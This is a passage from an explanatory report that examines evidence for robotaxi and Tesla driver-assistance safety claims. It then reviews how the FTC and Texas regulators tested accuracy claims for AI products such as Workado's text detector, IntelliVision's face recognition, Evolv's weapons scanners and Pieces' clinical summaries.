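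Jang compared the share of each crash type among driverless cars and human drivers. This didn't require mileage data, so the analysis could include every company that files federal reports. If 10 percent of crashes with human drivers are of some type and only 3 percent of driverless ones are, that type is under-represented among driverless crashes, whatever the total number. A language model sorted the crash descriptions into the types that NHTSA uses for its national sample of police-reported crashes. The comparison covered 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024, of which 576 had no human driver in the car.

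Two types of crash made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human drivers' crashes under every definition of a reportable crash that Jang tried. The share in which one vehicle turned across another's path, typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. The share with no other road user involved was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share, which fits the IIHS finding that Waymo's single-vehicle crash rate was 85 percent lower. The result for turning crashes is less certain, because the federal files contain no data for checking how accurately the model identified them.

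Other apparent differences disappeared when Jang changed the definition of a serious crash. When the definition included any crash after which a vehicle was towed, serious crashes while reversing seemed ten times as common among driverless cars. But companies tow a driverless car that cannot resume driving itself, even if it has little damage. When Jang counted only crashes in which the other vehicle was towed, no serious reversing crashes remained.

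In serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times another vehicle hit it. For human drivers as a whole, the ratio is one to one. Jang took the driverless figure from a field that records where the vehicles touched, because the written descriptions, which the companies supply, turned out to be slanted. The model was told to judge only by the point of contact, but it tended to follow the companies' account and identified just seven of the 26 crashes in which the driverless car hit the other vehicle. Another IIHS result, that Waymo's car was not the main contributor in 54 of the 64 crashes, is weaker because the researchers relied on the same kind of text. The slant matters less for the crash rate, which includes crashes regardless of blame.

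The IIHS study's small numbers limit what it can show about people outside cars. It counted three collisions with cyclists, which puts Waymo's rate slightly above the human rate, but the uncertainty interval runs from about 60 percent lower to nearly four times as high. Waymo's newer and larger record lists nine crashes that injured cyclists, compared with the 65 expected from its benchmark.

### Empty cars, easier roads and newer cars

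Teoh and colleagues say Waymo's rate of injury crashes is low partly because many of the cars that crash have no passengers to injure. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS count, 31 were empty. Of the crashes with empty cars, 81 percent caused only property damage, compared with 55 percent when somebody was on board.

In Jang's figures, somebody was hurt in 28 percent of serious driverless crashes overall but in 44 percent of those with passengers. If every car had carried passengers, there might have been about 1.6 times as many injury crashes. Applying this rough correction to the IIHS study would shrink Waymo's reduction in injury crashes from 81 to about 71 percent. Waymo replies that airbags fire whether or not anybody is in the car, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is as large as its reduction in injuries. The correction does not apply to the 68 percent figure, because that figure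 includes crashes without injuries.

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) cites an estimate that around half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers. Someone who gives up driving for Waymo may therefore replace each mile they drove with two Waymo miles. At the IIHS rates, total crashes should still fall, but by about 37 percent instead of 68. It would take a little over three Waymo miles for each mile replaced to cancel the benefit. The benefit is larger for someone who would otherwise have taken a human-driven taxi, since taxis also drive around empty.

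Waymo's cars have also mostly used slower streets than human drivers do. Nearly half of their crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of human crashes. Both sides of the comparison exclude freeways, but IIHS could not adjust further because nobody has mileage by speed limit. Slow streets could explain some of the reduction in injuries. But dense city streets have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, and Waymo's advantage is larger under its own benchmark, which accounts for location, than under the IIHS one.

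Robotaxis may also benefit from being fairly new cars, with good brakes and modern safety equipment. Swiss Re tested this by comparing Waymo with human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years. Waymo's claim rates were 86 percent lower for property damage and 90 percent lower for injuries, each two points less than the reduction against cars of all ages.

The human drivers in all these comparisons include some who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. That is the right baseline for predicting what happens if Waymo's cars replace average drivers. But the comparisons don't show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver, and nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. Professional drivers might also be a harder test. Miller (2026) quotes a report by the group Impact NYC, which says Waymo has fewer injury crashes than New York's taxi and ride-hailing fleet but a significantly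 higher rate of serious or fatal ones. Miller rejects the finding. Waymo's own count includes only about three such crashes, so classifying a handful of cases differently would change the rate a lot.

### The case that nobody knows yet

Zipper, who writes about car safety, made the sceptical case in Bloomberg in January 2026. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that the companies' numbers looked promising but that he had not seen "any unbiased, transparent analysis". Waymo pointed to the crash and location data on its website.

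A reply in the magazine The Argument, *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, quotes Timothy Lee of the newsletter Understanding AI, which regularly reviews Waymo's crash reports. Lee saw no obvious gap in Waymo's published crash data. He agreed that outside analyses would be more credible, but said "no one else has picked up the baton". (The reply's writer discloses that their spouse works at Google.) IIHS published an outside analysis six months later, and its results much weakened Liu's complaint, at least for Waymo. Zipper's article often treats all robotaxis together, and the doubts about Waymo's competitors remain.

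Software updates are a more lasting problem. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, suggested that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update, because the new version might drive worse. Waymo says it tests every major update before release. Its crash rates pool all versions, in part because dividing the miles by version would leave too few crashes to analyse. That argument is becoming weaker, because Waymo's cars covered more than 90 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that rate, a new version could cover as many miles as the whole IIHS sample in less than four months.

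Waymo's remote staff advise cars in confusing situations, and how much they contribute to safety is also unknown. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues that a safety claim is incomplete without an account of this "human babysitting". An outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, concluded that Waymo's remote assistance follows industry practice. The crash record measures the cars and remote staff together, as passengers experience them, so it cannot show how safe the cars would be with fewer staff per car.

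### Deaths

Fatal crashes are so rare that even Waymo's cars have not driven enough miles to show how their death rate compares with that of human drivers. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how many miles driverless cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths than people do. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet with no deaths would need to drive 3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million miles, or about 275 million.

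Waymo's 271.3 million miles come very close, but the calculation assumes a record with no deaths, and Waymo's cars have been in at least two fatal crashes. The Argument describes both. In one, a speeding driver hit a line of cars at a traffic light that included a Waymo, and killed a passenger in another car. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and then a different car hit and killed the rider. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reports a third death, in August 2026, after the period that Waymo's figures cover. A car in Dallas struck a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died.

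None of these accounts suggests that the Waymo caused the death. The crashes still belong in the comparison, because the human death rate also includes crashes in which most of the drivers did nothing wrong.

Zipper reported a calculation that makes Waymo's record look bad. By September 2025 Waymo had driven 127 million miles and been in two fatal crashes, one per 64 million miles, while Americans drive about 80 million miles for every death. The comparison again mismatches crashes and crashed vehicles, because a fatal crash often involves several vehicles and each counts as an involvement. The Argument puts the human figure at one involvement per 56 million miles, which makes Waymo's record slightly better than average. Koopman prefers to divide each death by the number of vehicles in the crash. By that method, Waymo's share is 0.47 deaths, and human drivers would have caused about 1.6 over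 the same distance.

Neither result is strong evidence. Over the distance Waymo had driven by June 2026, human drivers would have been involved in about five fatal crashes. If Waymo's cars were exactly as safe as human drivers, there would still be about a 14 percent chance of two or fewer such crashes. The human figure is also a national average for all kinds of roads. Waymo agrees that it has driven too few miles to draw conclusions about deaths alone, and Koopman thinks it will need around two billion. At the pace of early 2026, Waymo would reach that total in about 2035, though its fleet is growing.

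Waymo's combined category of serious injuries and deaths is a reasonable substitute for now, because cars that seriously injure far fewer people will probably kill fewer too. Under the company's rules, the two fatal crashes should be among the three crashes in that category.

### Cruise and Zoox

The IIHS study also found 50 possibly police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, the General Motors company that stopped its driverless service in October 2023, and ten involving Amazon's Zoox. The study gives no crash rate for either company because neither had released its mileage. An IIHS spokesman told Zipper that there wasn't enough data to judge the driverless taxis of Zoox or Tesla. Tesla's statistics for cars with a driver raise different problems.

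The crash descriptions provide only weak evidence. The researchers judged 35 percent of Cruise's reported crashes possibly police-reportable, compared with 18 percent of Waymo's, and more of Cruise's were side-on collisions. But a company with few minor crashes would also have a high share of serious ones. Cruise's driverless cars had 32 police-reportable crashes in San Francisco. Based on the IIHS's human crash rate for that area, Cruise did better than human drivers only if its cars drove more than about 13 million driverless miles there.

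## Crash statistics from Tesla

Most of the crash figures Tesla publishes are for driver assistance, which it sells as Autopilot and as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. This software steers and brakes, but a person in the driver's seat has to watch the road and take over when it makes a mistake, so its crash rate measures the software and the driver together. A few figures are for Tesla's robotaxis, some of which run without a safety monitor on board. Only the robotaxis without a monitor are directly comparable with Waymo's driverless cars.

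### Autosteer's missing miles

In January 2017 NHTSA reported that crash rates had fallen by almost 40 percent after Tesla installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps a car in its lane. The statement appeared in a report closing the agency's investigation of a fatal Autopilot crash. NHTSA calculated the figure from mileage and airbag data that Tesla supplied, and did not release the data.

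Quality Control Systems, a small research firm, sued to get the data and published its analysis in February 2019. Mileage records were incomplete for most of the 43,781 cars. For many of them, NHTSA had left out miles driven before the installation, which made the earlier crash rate look too high. Only 5,714 cars had complete records, and their crash rate rose 59 percent after the installation.

Tesla objected that the firm had ignored most of the cars. That is a fair criticism of the 59 percent figure, because cars with complete records may not be typical, but it does not make the 40 percent figure valid. The data also recorded only whether a car had Autosteer, not whether the driver was using it, so neither figure could measure the software's effect.

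### Autopilot on easier roads

Tesla began publishing its crash rates every quarter in 2018. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) examined the reports up to March 2021. In those reports, Teslas using Autopilot crashed 43 percent less often per mile than Teslas driven manually with safety features such as automatic emergency braking.

But drivers used Autopilot mainly on freeways, where crashes are rarer. In a study of 25 Teslas, 93 percent of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 miles per hour, compared with 30 percent of manual miles. A much larger study of American drivers had found 2.01 times as many crashes per mile off freeways as on them. If that ratio holds for Autopilot and f is its crash rate on freeways, its overall rate is

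0.93f + (0.07 × 2.01f) = 1.07f

In the larger study, only 28 percent of miles were on freeways. With that mix of roads, Autopilot's rate would be

0.28f + (0.72 × 2.01f) = 1.73f

Autopilot's published crash rate therefore has to rise by about 61 percent. The manual rate rises by only about 1 percent, because people drove manually on a fairly typical mix of roads. After this adjustment, Autopilot's average advantage shrinks from 43 to 10 percent, and in two of the eleven quarters its crash rate is slightly higher than the manual rate.

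Goodall also adjusted for age. Fewer than 1 percent of Tesla owners were under 25, compared with 12 percent of licensed drivers, and young drivers crash the most. With a typical mix of ages, Tesla's crash rates would have been about 11 percent higher. The adjustment matters when comparing Tesla drivers with the general public, but not much when comparing them with each other.

The 10 percent figure is uncertain. The 25 cars drove mostly around Boston, and the result depends heavily on the ratio of the crash rate on other roads to the rate on freeways. In Tesla's figures for 2025, that ratio is about 3.5 for serious crashes, instead of 2. With a ratio of 3.5, Autopilot's estimated crash rate would be higher than that of manual driving, though Tesla and Goodall define highways differently.

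### "10 times safer", then seven

In July 2025 Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, spoke of a car on FSD "being 10x safer". According to Hareyan of Torque News, Tesla's third-quarter report gave one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot technology, against a national average of one per 702,000 miles, a ratio of about nine.

In November 2025 Tesla stopped counting Autopilot miles, which are mostly on highways, and published figures for FSD alone. Tesla now claims "7x fewer major and minor collisions" on its web page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*. A collision is major if it sets off an airbag or another single-use restraint.

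Tesla says it estimates the national average by dividing the number of vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle had to be towed by the miles that all American vehicles drive. The vehicle count comes from a federal sample of police reports. Reuters examined the method in a May 2026 investigation, which Carrier Management republished. Ten of the eleven traffic-safety researchers Reuters consulted called the statistics misleading marketing.

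The largest known error comes from comparing figures that define a crash differently. The national figure includes many milder crashes that Tesla's leaves out, in which a car was towed but its airbags never fired. Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, recalculated the "10 times" claim for Reuters using only airbag crashes for both figures. The ratio fell to about three, and two other researchers checked the calculation. The same correction would cut the newer claim from seven times to a little over two.

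Tesla says it chose this federal sample because its crashes are the closest in severity to Tesla's own major collisions. That is reasonable, but the sample also records which crashes set off airbags, and Tesla did not use that information. Benedetti's correction may be slightly too large, since Tesla's definition of a major collision also covers crashes that trigger only a seat-belt tensioner.

Teslas are also newer, with an average age of 4.1 years compared with 12.8 for American vehicles, and most manufacturers have added automatic braking and similar features since the older cars were built. Tesla's own data give a rough idea of how much this matters. In 2025, people driving its early models, which lack such features, had 1.18 major collisions per million miles. People driving newer Teslas manually had 0.51, or 57 percent fewer. Combining this difference with Benedetti's correction would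 eliminate the sevenfold advantage. But the early models had only 189 major collisions, and they are too unusual a group to represent the average old car.

Nobody outside Tesla can put a size on the other problems:

- Tesla counts a crash against FSD only if the software was on within the last five seconds, while the federal crash-reporting order uses 30 seconds. The longer window would catch more crashes that FSD started, but also some that happened after the driver had calmly taken over.
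- A badly damaged car may be unable to send its data. In November 2025 Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, wrote that he knew of several fatal crashes about which Tesla says it received nothing. Manually driven Teslas lose their transmitters too, so this distorts the comparison with other cars more than the comparison between Teslas.
- Drivers decide when to switch FSD on, and they may avoid it in difficult traffic or bad light. Crashes in those conditions then count as manual driving.

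One error makes Tesla look worse by comparison. Its cars report crashes automatically, but the national average is too low because it leaves out crashes that nobody reported to the police. The undercount is probably smaller here than for most crashes, since people are more likely to call the police when a car needs towing.

Tesla did not answer Reuters' detailed questions. It acknowledges in its published methodology that the national estimate has limitations, but calls the safety improvement "clear and undeniable" because the improvement also appears when Tesla compares its own cars with each other.

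### Teslas with FSD on and off

Tesla is right that its own manually driven cars are a better baseline, because they record crashes in the same way and most have the same safety features. But Koopman pointed out that Tesla's highway figures gave 8.9 million miles per major collision with FSD and 5 million without it, a ratio of 1.8 instead of the 5.9 that Tesla got from the national average.

Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier it prepared for European regulators, gives fuller counts for North America from January to October 2025.

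| Type of road | Major collisions with FSD | Per million miles, FSD | Per million miles, manual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 142 | 0.118 | 0.213 | −45% |
| Main roads | 29 | 0.144 | 0.459 | −69% |
| Busier local streets | 162 | 0.383 | 0.760 | −50% |
| Minor local streets | 49 | 0.597 | 0.999 | −40% |

Across all roads, manually driven Teslas had 2.5 times as many major collisions per mile as Teslas using FSD. Part of that gap comes from where people use FSD, since 63 percent of FSD miles were on highways, compared with 46 percent of manual miles. Teslas using FSD had 382 major collisions. At the manual rate for each type of road, they would have had about 750 over the same miles, or about twice as many.

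With 382 collisions, chance cannot explain a twofold difference, but other differences between the two groups might explain some of it. According to the dossier, Tesla could not adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the manoeuvres, and readers should not treat the comparison as a causal estimate. Tesla's website promises, without that caution, that FSD "keeps you safer".

The two sets of figures also cover different cars, which the dossier describes but does not discuss. The FSD figures cover only cars with Hardware 4, a computer that Tesla introduced in 2023, while the manual figures appear to cover every Tesla with active safety features. The FSD cars are therefore newer on average, and people who use FSD may be more or less careful drivers than those who don't. Tesla could reduce these problems by comparing the same owners in the same cars with and without FSD.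 Better still, it could give free trials of FSD to randomly chosen owners and count all their crashes, whether or not FSD was on.

So far, the data support only the claim that people supervising FSD have about half as many serious collisions per mile as people driving other Teslas on similar types of road. That would be a large benefit if the software caused it. But the people supervising FSD may have prevented many crashes that it would have had alone, so the data cannot show that FSD drives better than a person, let alone seven times better.

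Reuters also interviewed nine former employees who had labelled FSD videos for training. They described cars that failed to brake for animals, stop for school buses or make way for emergency vehicles, and seven said they would not trust FSD to drive them. Their accounts are good evidence that these failures happen, but poor evidence of how often, because the employees saw only the clips managers assigned to them.

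### The California ruling

In December 2025 a California administrative law judge ruled that Tesla had marketed Autopilot deceptively. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which had brought the case, gave Tesla time to change its wording to avoid a 30-day suspension of its licence to sell cars. In February 2026 the department said Tesla had stopped using the term "Autopilot" to market its cars in California, and it did not impose the suspension.

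The case was about what Tesla called its products and how it described their abilities, so the ruling did not settle whether the crash statistics were misleading. Federal agencies had not settled that either by May 2026, when NHTSA referred Reuters' questions about the safety claims to the FTC. The FTC declined to comment and had taken no enforcement action against Tesla. In a letter published in June, two senators asked NHTSA whether it had ever checked the claims (Senator Markey's office, 2026).

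### Tesla's figures in Europe

European regulators have seen more of Tesla's evidence than the public has. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD in April 2026, and other EU countries can recognise that approval. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that the approval is based on a safety file that Tesla asked to keep sealed, although the dossier's summary statistics are public.

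Tesla says that it and RDW spent several months auditing the collision data by checking whether FSD had been on, removing duplicates and comparing the records with data from the cars. The audit is the closest thing to an outside check on the figures, but it could not correct for drivers choosing when to use FSD.

Emails that Reuters obtained raise doubts about how independent the wider review was. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla disputed a bill of €365,000 for five months of RDW's work. A week later, an RDW employee invited Tesla to suggest how RDW could reduce its effort. Tesla also argued that its own test reports should be enough, without an inspector travelling to watch the tests, and RDW offered to monitor some of them remotely.

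Tesla's trained drivers had no collisions while using FSD in about a million miles of tests on European roads, but this part of the European evidence is weaker than it looks. At the rates in the same dossier, ordinary European Tesla owners driving manually would have had about one collision, major or minor, over that distance and mix of roads, and about a one in three chance of having none.

The American results may not carry over to Europe. Europeans driving Teslas manually have 38 to 45 percent fewer major collisions per mile than North Americans do on the same types of road. On highways, their rate is 0.117 major collisions per million miles, almost the same as the American rate with FSD.

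Since the Dutch approval, Tesla has also published figures for European customers. Vasquez writes in *Tesla Published Its First European FSD Safety Report* that the first figures covered 23.6 million kilometres in the Netherlands up to 5 June, with 3.5 times fewer collisions than in manual driving. For the period up to 26 July, Tesla claimed 5.2 times fewer collisions in five countries. zecar reports that the comparison was with manually driven Teslas that had safety features on, in the same countries over the same period.

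Those conditions rule out differences between countries and seasons as explanations, but not differences between roads. About 70 percent of the Dutch FSD distance was on highways, where Tesla reported no collisions, compared with 45 percent of manual driving in Tesla's European data. If Dutch drivers follow the European pattern and Tesla did not adjust for road type, the mix of roads alone would produce a ratio of about 1.3. Accounting for it would reduce the first figure from 3.5 to about 2.7. That would still be a good result, but it comes from two months of driving by early customers.

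By October, eight EU countries allowed FSD. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, says in its *Q&A* (2026) that member states may vote on EU-wide approval on 15 December, and that Tesla now calls the product "Tesla Assisted Driving". Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, reports that RDW approved a lower cap on how far FSD may exceed the speed limit. Crash figures from before that change are for a version that could drive faster.

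### Robotaxis with a monitor on board

Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat who could intervene. By mid-January 2026 Tesla had reported 14 crashes. An outside estimate put the distance driven at roughly 800,000 miles, or one crash every 57,000 miles. *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026) compares this with Tesla's estimate that an average driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles. At that rate, an average driver would have between three and four minor collisions over the same distance.

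This comparison repeats Tesla's mistake in the opposite direction, because it includes robotaxi crashes that may be too minor to count in the human figure. Tesla counts a minor collision only if the impact changes the car's speed by at least 8 kilometres per hour, or about 5 miles per hour, while the federal order also covers gentler impacts. Of the five most recent crashes, two involved a robotaxi reversing into an object at 1 or 2 miles per hour. Only one, with a fixed object at 17 miles per hour, clearly meets Tesla's threshold, though collisions with a bus and a truck might. If the other nine were similar, between three and eight of the 14 would count. The robotaxis' record could be no worse than the human figure at the low end of that range, or about twice as bad at the high end.

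Waymo is a better comparison because it reports crashes under the same order. Its driverless cars had 7.4 reported crashes per million miles up to 2024, under the order's original rule, which covered more crashes than the current one. Tesla's rate was about 17.5 under the current rule, even though its cars had a person on board to prevent crashes. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because the 95 percent interval for Tesla's rate, based on 14 crashes, runs from about 10 to 29. Tesla's estimated mileage would have to be far too low to explain it. However, the two companies drove in different places, which could account for some of the difference.

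Outsiders cannot sort Tesla's crashes by severity the way the Insurance Institute sorted Waymo's, because Tesla has NHTSA withhold the crash descriptions as confidential business information. According to Senator Markey's office, Tesla is the only company that regularly does this. Gioino reports that Tesla did not respond to requests for comment.

### 380,000 miles without a "notable" incident

In July 2026 Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, told investors that the company's robotaxis had driven 380,000 miles without a safety monitor in the car, with "zero notable incidents". Tesla has not defined "notable". Elluswamy added that any reports involved others hitting a stationary Tesla, so the cars had evidently been in some collisions.

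The chance that human drivers would match this record depends on which crashes count as notable. Live in the Future's *Tesla's Robotaxi Drove 380,000 Miles With Zero Incidents* calculated that chance for injury crashes and police-reported crashes, using human crash rates from a Waymo study. The other two rows below use the human benchmark on Waymo's safety page.

| If "notable" means | Human rate per million miles | Expected in 380,000 miles | Chance of none |
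|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.08 | 92% |
| Airbag deployed | 1.61 | 0.61 | 54% |
| Any injury | 2.78 | 1.06 | 35% |
| Reported to the police | 4.85 | 1.84 | 16% |

Human drivers would therefore have had a reasonable chance of the same result under any of these definitions. Their true chances are probably higher, because the rates come from the busy districts where Waymo operates, while Reuters reported that several of Tesla's service areas were limited to quieter neighbourhoods outside city centres. Former employees also told Reuters that staff spent months filming and labelling the Austin zone before the launch, so a good record there may not carry over to streets without that preparation.

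By the rule of three, Tesla's cars would need to drive about 1.08 million miles without an injury crash to show that they have fewer per mile than human drivers. Live in the Future estimated that the fleet was covering about 70,000 miles a week in July. At that pace, it would have passed 1.08 million miles in early October, so an updated count with a stated definition of an incident would now be enough to test this.

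## What regulators and public auditors found when they asked for the evidence

American advertising law requires a company to have evidence for a factual claim before making it, and the FTC can demand to see that evidence. Its investigators can therefore ask what a company tested and how it trained its software, which outside researchers usually have to guess. The FTC has brought cases against sellers of an AI-text detector, face recognition software and weapons scanners. California also brought a case about how Tesla described its driver assistance, and Texas brought one about a medical software company's error rate.

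### The substantiation rule

Substantiation is the evidence a company must already hold for its claims. In a policy statement attached to a 1984 decision, the FTC says that advertisers need "a reasonable basis" for any objective claim, including an implied one. An advertiser that says "tests prove" must have the tests. For other claims, the FTC considers factors such as the harm a false claim would do, the cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts would think reasonable. Its *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* sets a higher standard for health and safety claims, which need scientific evidence.

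The FTC can win a case by showing that a company lacked adequate grounds for a claim, without proving the claim false. A company that advertises 98 percent accuracy without evidence breaks the law even if a later test finds 98 percent accuracy, although the FTC may then decide not to pursue the case. The FTC requests evidence from individual companies in private and rarely makes an investigation public before finishing it, so companies that produce good evidence may never appear in the public record.

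FTC orders usually demand "competent and reliable evidence". This means tests, studies or other evidence that qualified people have produced and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession generally accepts as accurate. The definition sets no minimum sample size and does not require an independent tester. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the standard for AI claims was still developing, but would probably require information about how the company trained and tested its model. The FTC's order against Workado is the most detailed guide to what the agency expects.

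### Workado's borrowed accuracy figure

Workado's 98 percent figure came from a test of a model the company had not built. According to the FTC's *Complaint* against Workado, students in Norway built the model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado did not train it further or test it on the marketing copy customers submitted. For about a year, Workado charged $49 a month for unlimited use of the model.

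| Workado's advertising | The FTC's complaint |
|---|---|
| 98.3 percent accurate | 98.3 percent on academic text, at best 74.5 percent on other text |
| Trained on blog posts, Wikipedia, essays and more | Trained only on research abstracts |
| Detects text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard | Trained only on text from ChatGPT |

The students had published their results for both kinds of text in a Norwegian thesis. But Workado's advertisements described different training data, so customers had little reason to look for the thesis.

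An FTC official said in the agency's announcement that the product "did no better than a coin toss", but that comparison understates the model's performance. The model detected only 53.2 percent of non-academic AI text. If that figure and the 74.5 percent come from the same test, and half of the test's texts were written by people, the model correctly identified about 96 percent of the human writing, whereas a coin toss would misidentify half of it. The complaint more carefully limits the comparison to users who want to know whether a detector would catch their AI-written copy.

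The FTC issued its final order in August 2025. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, Workado may not advertise how well any AI detector works unless it holds competent and reliable evidence each time it makes the claim. It must keep the records behind that evidence, including:

- the test plan, with the reasons for choosing the method and the metric
- the test data, their sources, and the mix of examples
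- any processing of the test data, and how it differed from the processing of the training data
- the steps taken to keep training examples out of the test
- the reasons why the test data suit the product's expected uses
- the statistical analysis, including counts of each kind of error

Workado's original claim would have failed on the fifth item. The company had to email its subscribers about the settlement. It must also keep any test or complaint that casts doubt on its claims, and send the FTC compliance reports for several years. Workado paid nothing for the original claim, but the order lasts 20 years and each violation could cost up to $53,088.

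The order also requires the evidence to be sufficiently recent, a requirement missing from the FTC's 2024 order against the scanner company Evolv. Recency matters for a detector because new language models may write differently from the ones in an old test. CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors’ capabilities* describes this requirement as a duty to retest every time Workado repeats a claim, but the order allows Workado to rely on an existing test if it is recent enough.

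Customers may not see any of this evidence. In its May 2025 summary of the proposed order, *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order*, the FTC said that Workado would have to describe its evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. The final order does not require this, although one of its definitions still mentions a provision on a "Public Statement". In letters to two groups that had commented on the proposal, the FTC did not explain the discrepancy and said the order became final without modifications.

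The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked the FTC to make Workado submit its detector for independent testing. The FTC declined, replying that a company's evidence "can include independent testing" but that the order was already adequate. Workado can therefore still test its own product and keep the results private, as long as it can produce good evidence when the FTC asks.

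### IntelliVision and the federal face tests

IntelliVision sells face recognition software that its parent company builds into home security systems. It told business customers that its accuracy was among the highest on the market, and it promised "zero gender or racial bias" on its website.

Anyone could have checked both claims, because NIST tests face recognition programs and publishes the results. A program makes a false match when it takes two people for the same person, which could let a stranger control somebody's home. It makes a false non-match when it fails to recognise somebody, which would lock out the owner. NIST has found that many programs make more false matches for women than for men, and more for African, East Asian and American Indian faces than for Eastern European ones.

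IntelliVision submitted its software to NIST in 2019, 2022 and 2023. According to the FTC's *Complaint* against the company, the software's error rates differed by sex and region of birth, and in December 2023 it was not among the 100 programs with the lowest false non-match rates. That ranking contradicts a claim to be among the most accurate, although it does not show how far the software was behind the leaders, and programs well down the list could still be good enough for a front door. Any real difference between groups disproves a claim of "zero" bias, so that claim is even harder to defend.

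The FTC's investigation also turned up facts that NIST's tests could not have revealed. IntelliVision said it had trained its software on millions of faces, but it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variations of those images. The company also had no adequate tests to support its claim that a photo or video could not fool the software. In its complaint, the FTC calls the claims about market-leading accuracy and training data false or misleading. It leaves open whether the claims about bias and about fooling the software were false or only unsupported. The FTC finalized its order against IntelliVision in January 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims*.

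### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv Technologies sells walk-through scanners to stadiums, hospitals and more than 800 American schools. It advertised that the scanners detect weapons more accurately than metal detectors, ignore harmless objects such as keys, and cut labour costs by 70 percent.

As with a medical test, making a scanner more sensitive usually produces more false alarms. The FTC said that Evolv's scanners reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was brought into a school in October 2022 and used to stab a student. The school then raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50 percent. If that means half of all people without a weapon set off the alarm, a school with 1,000 students would search about 500 of them every morning. Evolv's claims about accuracy and labour costs might each be true at some setting, but a school needs both to be true at the same setting.

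Evolv also advertised a test by a "fully independent third party", the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security at the University of Southern Mississippi. The FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design the test, worked with the center to remove negative findings from the report, and sponsored lunches at the center's conferences (Ferguson, 2024, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*).

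NBC Chicago reports that there are two versions of the results. The public 25-page version showed the scanner doing relatively well at an Ohio stadium in 2021. A 52-page version became public only because somebody released it by mistake in response to a records request from the technology publication IPVM. It shows that the scanner detected most guns but missed two very small handguns, and caught only 58 percent of knives. A school that read only the shorter report would not have learned from it that the scanner was much worse at finding knives than guns.

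In December 2024 a federal court approved a settlement that lets some schools cancel their contracts. It covers schools that signed between April 2022 and June 2023, but not those that had first tried the scanners for at least 30 days, bought 15 or more, or added more after their first 45 days of use. The excluded schools presumably had a better chance to see how the scanners performed. Schools that cancel owe nothing further but do not get back what they have already paid. Ferguson explains that the Supreme Court has limited this kind of FTC case to orders about future conduct. He considered even the right to cancel to be at "the very edge" of the agency's authority.

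### A hallucination rate in Texas

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises hospital patients' records. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001 percent and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which is the same threshold. The Texas attorney general investigated and announced a settlement in September 2024. The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm* quotes the state's conclusion that the figures were "likely inaccurate".

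If the rate refers to summaries, then by the rule of three, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 of them without finding a severe error to establish a rate that low. At two minutes each, that is 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person. Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, so it had enough to sample. If the rate counts only errors that doctors reported, it leaves out every error they overlooked. And if it refers to sentences, a long summary could be much more likely to contain an error than the advertised figure suggests.

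The definition of "severe" matters at least as much. In the study of three AI scribes, changing the instruction for what to count raised the share of faulty notes from 28 to 97 percent. Pieces told The HIPAA Journal that it had stated its rate accurately, using an independently developed system that classifies errors by severity. It said that no industry-wide system exists, and objected that the attorney general's announcement raised safety concerns that do not appear in the agreement. The state's phrase "likely inaccurate" is not a measurement, so the true rate remains in dispute.

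The five-year agreement imposes no fine. It requires Pieces to explain clearly what any advertised measure means and how the company calculated it. *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company* reports that Pieces may hire an independent auditor instead. Pieces must also tell customers what kinds of data it used in training and what risks it knows of. Unlike Workado's records, these explanations must go to buyers, so a hospital could see whether "1 in 100,000" refers to summaries or sentences.

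### How much a settlement proves

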